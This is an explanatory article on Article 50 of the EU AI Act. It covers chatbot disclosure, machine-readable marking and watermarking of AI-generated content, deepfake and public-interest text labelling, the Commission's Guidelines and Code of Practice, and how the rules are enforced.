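# Article 50 of the EU AI Act: disclosing chatbots, marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes

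## What does Article 50 require, of whom, and since when?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies and other organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain kinds of AI-generated content. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules vary by risk: it bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and sets transparency rules for systems that could mislead people. Article 50 contains those transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

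The *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), better known as the Guidelines, is the fullest official interpretation of Article 50. It comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not binding. According to the Guidelines, the article is meant to reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale, and it imposes four separate duties, two on providers, who make AI systems, and two on deployers, who use them.

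| Paragraph | Who owes it | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously artificial; the law authorises the system for fighting crime (unless the public uses it to report crimes) |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated or AI-altered images, video, audio and text, and make such content detectable | The system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input; the law authorises it for fighting crime |
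| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system that it is operating | The law permits the system for fighting crime |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that a deepfake, or a text informing the public on a matter of public interest, is AI-generated or AI-altered | The law authorises the use for fighting crime; for texts, human review or editorial control plus editorial responsibility; a lighter regime for artistic, satirical and fictional deepfakes |

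One product can fall under several rows. A chatbot that also generates pictures must identify itself as AI and mark the pictures, and a business that uses it to make a deepfake must also label the deepfake. Article 50(3) covers software that infers people's emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data such as faces and voices. Giving notice does not make such a system lawful, and the Act largely bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

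### One advertisement, five parties

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An example is an AI-generated advertisement that shows a famous actor praising a brand of coffee when the actor never took part in it.

The company that sells the video generator is the provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, whether for money or for free. The provider must ensure that every clip leaves the generator with a mark that software can read, regardless of who the customers are or what they do with the clips.

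The advertising agency that typed the prompts is the deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes. The agency must add a label that viewers can see or hear. Its animators and web designers are not themselves deployers, and the agency keeps the duty even if it hires a freelancer to run the software. The European Commission also expects deployers in long production chains to take proportionate measures, such as contracts with distributors, so that the label is still there when the audience first sees the clip.

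The coffee company that commissioned the advertisement has no obligations under Article 50 if it made no decisions about whether or how the agency used AI. The Commission defines "authority" over a system as responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used, and says that technical control is not necessary. A client that insists on a synthetic actor and directs how the agency makes one could therefore find it hard to argue that it only commissioned the work.

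Article 50 also places no obligations on the social media platform that carries the advertisement, or on a broadcaster or hosting service that only transmits other people's material. The Commission "strongly" encourages such companies to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not require them to. Platforms may have obligations under other laws, chiefly the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

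Finally, suppose a fan of the actor makes a deepfake parody at home and posts it. The fan need not label it, because the Commission treats deepfakes that individuals generate in a personal capacity and share on social media as personal use outside the Act. This exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or act for a business. The provider still has a duty to mark the output, so the fan's clip should carry a mark. Likewise, the Commission says that a deepfake on a family Christmas card needs a mark from the generator's maker, but the family need not label it.

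An agency that builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer, so it must mark the output and label the deepfakes. A company that retrains someone else's generator on new data and puts it into service under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system, while the original maker stays responsible for the original.

### Companies abroad, open-source systems and bare models

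Article 50 can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU. A provider is covered if it puts its system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output, although the European Commission adds that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough by itself. A deployer is covered if it foresees that its content will circulate in the EU, and the Commission considers that anyone who posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet foresees this. This broad reading covers nearly any business that publishes a deepfake on the open web, but it leaves open how an authority in Lisbon, for example, would collect a fine from a small agency in Manila.

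The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. The developer of an image generator that anyone may download and modify must therefore ensure its output is marked, as with a commercial one.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to models. A model is the trained network alone, while a system is the working product around it, such as an app with a text box. A company that publishes only a model therefore has no marking duty. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product and offers it under their own name. The Commission still encourages model makers to build in marking, because that makes compliance easier for everyone who builds on the model. A company that makes both the model and the product can meet its duties in either one.

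Scientific research is also exempt, as long as the system and its outputs serve no other purpose. Researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI from a human don't have to tell participants which one they are hearing. If the researchers later offer the same system to the public, the duties apply in full.

### The dates

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 to every system within its scope, including those already on the market, with one exception. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to give providers of generative systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Lawmakers said this would let providers adapt without disrupting the market. Companies could not be sure of the extension until the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into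 force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

The delay covered only marking. A chatbot with a built-in image generator that was on sale in July had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, but had until 2 December to start marking its images. A generator launched in September had to mark its output from the first day. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, is misleading on this point. It presents the delay as a general exception for systems placed on the market before August, directly after a sentence that covers both providers' marks and deployers' labels. The Omnibus and the Guidelines both limit the delay to Article 50(2). A newspaper or agency that relied on that page to postpone its labels until December had no legal basis for doing so.

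Nobody has to go back and mark or label what AI systems produced before 2 August 2026, except for some texts. If a deployer generated an article on a matter of public interest in July and published it in August or later, it needs a label unless a human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The official statements on deepfakes do not quite agree. The European Commission's Guidelines exempt deepfakes generated before 2 August, whenever they first appeared. Its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), another page of questions and answers, describes the exemption as covering deepfakes "generated and already made available" by then. A clip made in July and first shown in September would therefore be exempt under the Guidelines but not under that page. The Guidelines are the later and more considered text, but a cautious deployer would label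 the clip.

### Who enforces the article

Member states enforce Article 50 through the EU's existing system for enforcing product rules. Each state designates market surveillance authorities, which can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, even if they were not deceived themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions.

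Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, is the sole supervisor of two groups of systems, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model (one fit for many different tasks, like those behind the main chatbots), where the same company or corporate group developed both. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office supervises deployers of these systems only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. So if the video generator used for the coffee advertisement runs on its maker's own general-purpose model, the AI Office checks the mark and a national authority checks the agency's label.

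A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. In such cases, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give them access to its AI system. The Office can close a case by making a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

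Fines for breaching Article 50 go up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to EUR 300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of EUR 2 million risks at most EUR 60,000. When setting a fine, authorities have to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and how far the company cooperated.

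Member states were slow to designate national authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list showed national contact points for only eight of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). That count is now old, and it is only a rough measure because a state may have designated an authority without appearing on the list. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate one. No enforcement case under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this, because most of the duties had applied for only four months, and the marking duty for existing generators had begun that week.

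### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" but doesn't specify which techniques qualify. The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is meant to fill that gap. It has one section for providers on marking and detection, and one for deployers on labels.

The AI Office called for participants to help draft the Code of Practice on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and member states. They published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member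 states, did the same on 9 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão.

Calling the Code "adequate" does not give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council state explicitly in the Omnibus. EU product law often grants this presumption to manufacturers that follow a recognised standard, and authorities must then treat the product as compliant until they show otherwise. Parliament and Council also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission may now impose common rules only if it finds a code inadequate.

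Companies that sign the Code get easier supervision, because authorities will focus on whether they follow it. Authorities may also count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine. A company can sign either section or both, but it must accept every commitment in a section it signs. It can withdraw by letter.

Companies may refuse to sign the Code, but they must then show by other means that they comply, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their systems. The European Commission also says they should carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code, so in practice the Code is the benchmark for them too.

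About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 names. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers', including 56 that signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section, and so did Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators. Signatories of the deployers' section include advertising networks such as Dentsu and McCann, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa, and the National Bank of Romania.

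Midjourney and Stability AI, two of the best-known image-generation companies, are not among the Code's 266 signatories. Neither are ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, xAI, Adobe, Amazon, Apple or TikTok. They must still do whatever Article 50 requires for their products, and some may have sound marking systems of their own. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI-generated content the Code reaches, because one large image generator can produce more of it than a hundred small signatories combined.

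### The status of the Guidelines

The Code deals with how to mark and label content, while the Guidelines explain which systems and content the article covers and which exceptions apply. The Commission published a draft of the Guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June, according to its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026). It published the final text on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began.

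The Commission only approved the content of the Guidelines that day. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that the Commission would formally adopt the Guidelines only when all the translations were ready, and that they would apply only from then on. Article 50 therefore took effect in August without any formally applicable guidance. The Commission seems to have adopted the Guidelines in the autumn. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, says the Commission "adopted" them and offers them in 23 languages, but gives no reference to the Official Journal.

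Formal adoption probably matters little to companies. The Guidelines are not binding even after adoption, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court has not yet ruled on Article 50, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the Guidelines as their primary reference until it does.

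## When must people be told about a chatbot, a deepfake or an AI-written text?

Every notice and label under Article 50 must be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings, and available no later than a person's first contact with the system or content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this applies to each person separately, so later viewers must also be given the label by the time they first see the content.

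### Chatbots and AI agents

Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission interprets direct interaction as a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what a person writes, says or does, even if the exchange is only one question and one answer. Customer-service chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and social media bots all qualify, but spam filters and recommender systems do not. The duty does not apply when a call-centre employee uses an AI tool to prepare answers, because the customer is dealing with the employee. But a company cannot avoid the duty just by having a human on standby. If a helpdesk mixes human and AI replies, it must disclose the AI ones, except those that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

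The Act does not prescribe wording. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough, as is a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a mark that only software can read is not enough. The Commission also considers the word "assistant" too ambiguous. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, because customers cannot tell from it whether AI is answering them, and "this system uses LLMs" only names a technology (large language models).

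One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more vulnerable or the stakes are higher: with children and elderly people, with AI companions that users may become attached to, and in financial, legal or health advice. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests the person is confused about this.

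No notice is necessary if it is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI, a standard borrowed from EU consumer law. The European Commission accepts this exception only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if every player can tell what they are. It does not cover a helpdesk chatbot or a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

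The Commission goes further for systems open to the general public. It says the provider cannot rely on the exception at all if the users include children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious. Even the maker of a famous chatbot would therefore be unwise to skip the notice. But the Commission does not apply this rule consistently, since its examples of obvious AI include assistants built into home appliances, which children and elderly people also use.

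AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, have to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. The Commission reasons that people need to know who authorised the agent and who is accountable for what it does. A restaurant that receives a booking from an agent would learn which customer sent it. The rule is sensible, but Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are dealing with AI, so a provider could argue that the Act gives no basis for making agents disclose whom they act for.

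Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will encounter a human or another machine. In that case, they must design it to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human. It must also remind its own user that it is AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. The law firm Reed Smith points out in *Always read the label* that it is difficult in practice for companies to make these notices clear without losing the efficiency for which they adopted the agent.

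### What counts as a deepfake

Deployers must label deepfakes, so they first have to decide whether an image, recording or video is one. Under Article 3(60) of the Act, AI-generated or AI-altered content is a deepfake if it meets four conditions:

1. It resembles something. The European Commission requires a high level of similarity in recognisable features, but not an exact copy.
2. What it resembles is "existing".
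3. What it resembles is a person, object, place, entity or event. This covers almost anything, including voices, animals and consumer goods.
4. It would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

Authenticity concerns how content was made and truthfulness concerns whether what it conveys is correct, so content can be a deepfake even if every word in it is true. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results.

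Whether content is a deepfake depends on how it would appear to its likely audience in context, not on the deployer's intentions. *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a commentary on the draft Guidelines by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a company cannot avoid the label by showing that it never meant to deceive anyone. Cinema audiences don't expect scenery to be real, so a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, although a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor is. Minor retouching, such as colour correction or removing a passer-by, does not usually create a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph might.

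#### The dispute over "existing"

The most controversial part of the definition is the word "existing". The European Commission considers it enough that the subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. DLA Piper notes in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) that the person shown therefore need not be a real, identifiable individual. A photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can be a deepfake. Content falls outside the definition if it is plainly unrealistic and could not mislead, such as a picture of an elephant driving a car or a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. In *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte gives the example of a party of human-sized capybaras, which is synthetic but not a deepfake. The firm adds that the law is uncertain at the boundary between realistic and unrealistic content.

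Media companies objected to this reading while the Guidelines were still a draft. The *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* from egta, a trade association for companies that sell television and radio advertising, argued that the Commission had departed from the text and intent of Article 3(60) by replacing "existing" with the broader "realistic". The signatories predicted legal uncertainty and "systemic over-labelling", including of content that is clearly fictitious or deceives nobody. Some technology companies also hoped for a narrower definition in the final text, but according to Reed Smith they did not get one.

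The critics have a good case based on the Act's wording. If any realistic subject is enough, the word "existing" adds very little, because the fourth condition already excludes content that nobody would believe. Under the Commission's own test for resemblance, deployers compare the content objectively with the subject it simulates. This test is also hard to apply to invented subjects, because a portrait of an invented woman has no original to compare it with.

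The Commission argues mainly from the rule's purpose, which is to reduce deception, misinformation and fraud. An invented doctor who recommends a fake medicine can do as much harm as an imitation of a real doctor. The text also allows the broader reading if "resembles existing persons" means "looks like the sort of people who exist". That reading seems less natural, but the Court of Justice often gives weight to a law's purpose and could accept it.

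The narrower reading would mainly exempt invented people in anonymous settings, such as synthetic models and influencers. A video of an invented politician outside a real parliament would still be a deepfake, because it resembles an existing place. EASA (2026), an alliance of advertising self-regulatory bodies, told the Commission that the definition particularly affects the advertising sector. Under the Guidelines, a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake as long as the picture does not mislead viewers about the car. However, an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake.

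The letter that egta published also criticised the Commission for judging content by its effect on the most easily misled viewer rather than the average one. The final Guidelines keep this approach, so content may be a deepfake even if it would fool only the children or elderly people in its foreseeable audience. The Act's wording supports the Commission, because Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably well-informed person, whereas Article 3(60) refers only to "a person". Deployers only have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, so a company that puts a video in a staff newsletter need not assume that the whole public will see it.

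### Art, satire and fiction

A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work. The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission's examples are a film with a digital replica of a dead actor, music that imitates an existing artist's style, and a manipulated picture that mocks a politician's decisions.

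The lighter rule applies only if the audience can recognise that the work is art, satire or fiction. If this is unclear, the ordinary rule applies. The lighter rule also does not cover purely informative or commercial content, such as a teleshopping video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product. A work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. A documentary maker who recreates a historical speech with AI will therefore probably need an ordinary label, although the Commission accepts that some documentaries and advertisements may qualify as evidently creative.

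Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, the disclosure can appear beside the video on a website, on an exhibition leaflet or cinema ticket, or on a disc's packaging. The Code also mentions end credits, which is odd because it requires disclosure no later than the first exposure. A film-maker would be safer putting the notice at the beginning.

### Texts on matters of public interest

The labelling duty for text is much narrower than the one for deepfakes. It covers only texts published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may want to debate.

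The rule covers an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision and a weather service's AI-generated storm warning on social media. It doesn't cover a fantasy novel, or ordinary advertising copy unless the copy makes claims about subjects such as health or sustainability. It also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because nobody has published it. As more people get their news from chatbots, the rule leaves out a growing share of what they read, although users must still be told that the chatbot is AI.

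A covered text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is having another AI system review the text. The public must be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

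If someone uses AI to rewrite or add to an article after an editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. The newspaper must then label the article or have a person review it again. Publishers whose software automatically shortens or rewords articles after approval could easily break this rule by accident.

The exemption suits established media well. Under the European Commission's Code, news organisations already subject to media regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that names the responsible person and describes how reviews work. The argument for trusting publishers is that they are already responsible for what they publish. egta and its co-signatories made this argument about media companies in general, citing their strict standards, regulatory oversight and human editorial responsibility.

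With this exemption, readers cannot tell from a missing label whether a human wrote an article or an editor checked one written entirely by AI. Authorities may also find abuse hard to prove, because the Code does not require publishers to document the review of each text. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper that illustrates an edited article with a deepfake photograph must still label the photograph.

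### What the label looks like

The deployers' section of the Code describes a free EU icon built around the letters "AI". It has three variants: one with the word "generated" for content made entirely by AI, one with "modified" for content that AI has partly changed, and a basic version with only the letters. According to the European Commission, people who tested the designs in several member states noticed and understood the icon significantly better when it included one of these words. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that the basic version is meant to be used with the deployer's own wording or an interactive layer that gives more detail.

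Even signatories don't have to use the icon and may instead use an equivalent label that meets the Code's design rules. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, likewise explains that labelling is mandatory but labellers may choose which icon to use, in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*, which presents a Slovenian set of icons.

The Code also specifies where and when signatories should place ordinary labels:

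| Content | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Image | On the image, where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner | As soon as a person sees the image |
| Video | On the picture, where nothing covers it | At the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible |
| Audio | A short spoken notice in the language of the recording or in English, plus a visual label if there is a screen | At the start, with reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions |
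| Text | Above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning | As soon as a person sees the text |

People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. It should normally be part of the content itself, so that it stays there when others share the file, but an overlay that appears to be on the content is also acceptable. The repeated labels in video and audio are for people who tune in late or see or hear only a clip. A deployer can label just the AI-written part of a text. If only a company's staff will see a deepfake, such as a training video, a notice in the room or on the website before it starts is enough.

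### Private deepfakes and the role of platforms

The largest gap in these rules is that when a private person makes a deepfake and shares it on social media, Article 50 requires neither that person nor the platform to label it, however many people see it. The file should still carry the provider's mark, but viewers will not notice it unless they or the platform check for it.

The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. Its Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure as prominently labelling deceptively realistic images, audio and video and giving users an easy way to flag such content. The European Commission notes that this measure covers more than Article 50(4) because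 it applies regardless of who made the content and whether they used AI.

But this duty is weaker. Platforms must take reasonable and effective measures against systemic risks, but labelling is only one of the options, so the law does not guarantee a label on any particular video. Smaller platforms have no such duty. The provision also refers to "existing" persons, objects and places, in almost the same words as the AI Act, so a Court ruling on that word in one law could affect how the other is interpreted.

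A label does not make unlawful content lawful. Labelled deepfakes can still be misleading advertising, infringe a trademark or breach data protection law, and sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent can still be criminal. The Commission says that anyone judging whether content is illegal should disregard the label and apply only the relevant law. This does not always work if that law depends on whether people are deceived. In March 2026 COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, warned of this problem in a Danish bill to protect people against deepfakes. The bill required a likelihood of confusion. A label under Article 50(4) could remove that likelihood, and the person imitated would then lose the bill's protection. COMMUNIA urged Denmark to rely on personality rights instead and, where necessary, to strengthen its criminal law.

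## How must AI-generated content be marked and made detectable?

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate and to give people a means of detecting it. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider that does only one of these does not comply. A provider is therefore in breach if only it can read its watermark, even if the watermark is excellent.

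A mark is machine-readable if software can find, recognise and extract it without human help. People who may see or hear the content must have access to a means of detection that gives a result they can understand. They must be informed no later than their first exposure to the content, but most people see a picture before they think of checking it. The Commission resolves this by treating "first exposure" as the moment when someone wants to verify the content and opens the detection tool, so marks mainly help people who are already suspicious.

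### What needs a mark

The duty covers images, audio, video and text, including virtual reality and content that is only partly AI-made. In a video with sound, both the picture and the sound need marks. The headline of Jonniaux's *AI Act* (2026) announced that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce from 2 December. That is an exaggeration, because the Guidelines leave out several kinds of output:

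- source code, including the comments in it, because it is written for computers to run
- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and button labels
- traffic between machines, such as messages between AI agents, if no human sees it
- intermediate material in the production of films, games or advertisements, although the final output needs a mark
- strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, that only a limited group of professionals will see and that safeguards keep inside the company

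The Commission reasons that Article 50(2) exists to prevent deception and that these outputs are unlikely to deceive the public. It also allows video games and virtual reality that AI generates in real time to go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records the content, and users know it is AI-generated.

The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission's test is whether the AI system changes the meaning, style or intent of the content:

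| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Blurring a face | Swapping a face |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into a colour one | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Removing noise from a recording | Imitating a specific person's voice |

Translation is the most surprising exemption, since the AI system generates every word and a bad translation can change the meaning. The Commission apparently assumes that a translation keeps the original's meaning, whereas a summary involves decisions about what to leave out. If a product does both, only its summaries need marks. The provider of a general chatbot may find it easier to mark every long answer than to classify each request.

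### Four qualities, "as far as this is technically feasible"

The provider's marks and detection tools must together have four qualities, which the European Commission defines as follows:

- **Effective:** people can use them to distinguish the provider's AI-generated content from other content.
- **Reliable:** they identify this content accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system can generate.
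- **Robust:** they still do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** they work together with other providers' marks and tools, whichever techniques each provider uses.

The Code of Practice adds detail but few numerical thresholds. Marks should survive cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. Signatories must show "low error rates", but the Code sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may test their systems against internal benchmarks. An authority that considers a watermark too weak will therefore have no agreed figure to cite.

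The Act requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission considers a solution feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology. This is an objective test, so a start-up cannot argue that a standard technique is infeasible because it lacks the engineers. But providers do not have to use a technique that is not yet developed or on the market.

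The "state of the art" is what the field accepts as good practice based on consolidated findings, not necessarily the latest research. Providers must update their systems as the state of the art advances. One weakness of this standard is that it depends partly on what the industry already does. If every company's text watermarks are fragile, a fragile watermark may be all the law requires.

Cost can also justify a weaker solution where better marking would achieve little. For example, the Commission says metadata alone is enough for an AI system built into a car's navigation system if technical measures stop the output from leaving the car.

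### Why the Code requires two marks

Signatories of the Code's provider section must normally use at least two marks on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. This is because no single technique currently has all four qualities, according to the European Commission's final text. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, goes further, saying that no technical solution at all has all four today. Signatories may switch to another technique, or to a single one, if they can prove it works at least as well.

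The Code does not name a standard for signed metadata, but IPTC says that only C2PA, the main open industry standard, fits the description. Signed metadata works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record stating that an AI system made the image, and when.
2. Software computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the record.
3. The provider signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds.
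4. Anyone can then check the signature with the provider's public key, recompute the hash and compare the two codes.

A successful check shows who signed the record and that neither the image nor the record has changed since. The signature does not prove that the record is true, so the checker must still trust the signer. The Code relaxes the rules on protecting keys for generators that run on a user's own computer, where it may be impossible to keep a key secret.

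The main weakness of signed metadata is that it is attached to the file and is not part of the image. A screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and nothing in the new file shows that there ever was any. A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the pixels. However, people usually need the right provider's detector to read it, whereas anyone with C2PA software can read signed metadata. The Code therefore uses the watermark as a backup.

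Providers may also use fingerprinting or logging, which means keeping a record of outputs or short codes computed from them, but this is not enough by itself. Signatories that do so may record only outputs, and must let users control what is logged and how long it is kept.

### Text

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) need no watermark. The Code sets this threshold because current techniques have at least basic reliability from that length, and it expects the threshold to fall.

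This leaves out most social media posts. The Guidelines exempt only much shorter outputs, such as single words and captions, so a fake 100-word eyewitness account seems to fall under Article 50(2) even though signatories need not watermark it. They are presumably excused because reliable watermarking is not yet feasible for such short texts.

Signatories may also restrict access to their text watermark detectors to verified experts, including authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. The Code allows this because these detectors can give misleading results. A false result could seriously harm someone, such as a student accused of cheating. But the Guidelines require the means of detection to be available to the people who may be exposed to the content, and most readers of AI-written text are not verified experts. The restriction is meant to last only until better detectors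 become established, but the Code sets no date for that.

### From the generator to the fact-checker

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of Cologne Cathedral surrounded by floodwater, and the provider has signed the Code. Its software first embeds a watermark in the pixels and then adds the digitally signed metadata. Adding the watermark after signing would change the image, so the hash check would fail.

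The user posts the picture on a social network, which removes the metadata, as it is allowed to. A signatory whose AI system had edited the picture before it was posted would have had to make its best efforts to keep the metadata. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing it, although providers of open-source systems only have to advise against this. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for removing marks.

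A fact-checker then receives a screenshot of the post. The screenshot contains no metadata, so she must look for a watermark, but she does not know which company's generator made the image. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's system in turn.

When she reaches the right one, the tool reports finding that provider's watermark. It must show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. She can download a signed report to use as evidence, with a hash of the image, a timestamp and the name of the tool. The provider must then delete the uploaded image immediately.

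Detection tools must be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests if the tool is expensive to run. Fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, civil society organisations and authorities never have to pay.

A picture may be AI-generated even if no tool finds a mark in it. The generator may not mark its output, or the mark may have been lost.

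Signatories must make this search easier by 2 February 2027. They can choose one or more of four solutions:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors
- a "signpost", a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- another solution that works comparably well

With a signpost, the fact-checker's software could immediately identify where to send the screenshot, if the signpost survived. But if one company chooses signposts and another joins a shared detector, she may still need several tools. The deadline comes from the Code, so it binds only signatories.

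### What changed between the drafts

The independent experts who wrote the Code dropped or weakened many of their original proposals. The table compares the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) and the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), both by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, with the final text.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 (final) |
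|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each step in making and editing the content | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Signed certificate of origin for text | Required | Optional | Dropped |
| Marks built into open-weight models (models anyone can download) | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without needing a mark | Required of makers of models that others build on | Optional | Optional |
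| Built-in function for adding a visible label | Required, on by default | Optional | Optional |
| Second watermark that anyone can read | Not included | Required for images, audio and video | One of the options for February 2027 |
| Indication of how certain a detection result is | Required | Required where feasible | Dropped |

In their introduction to the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues explained that they had made voluntary any measures that went beyond the Act's obligations. They did not say which participants, member states or members of the European Parliament had asked for which change. The Guidelines later supported them on one point, confirming that providers need not record the full history of their content.

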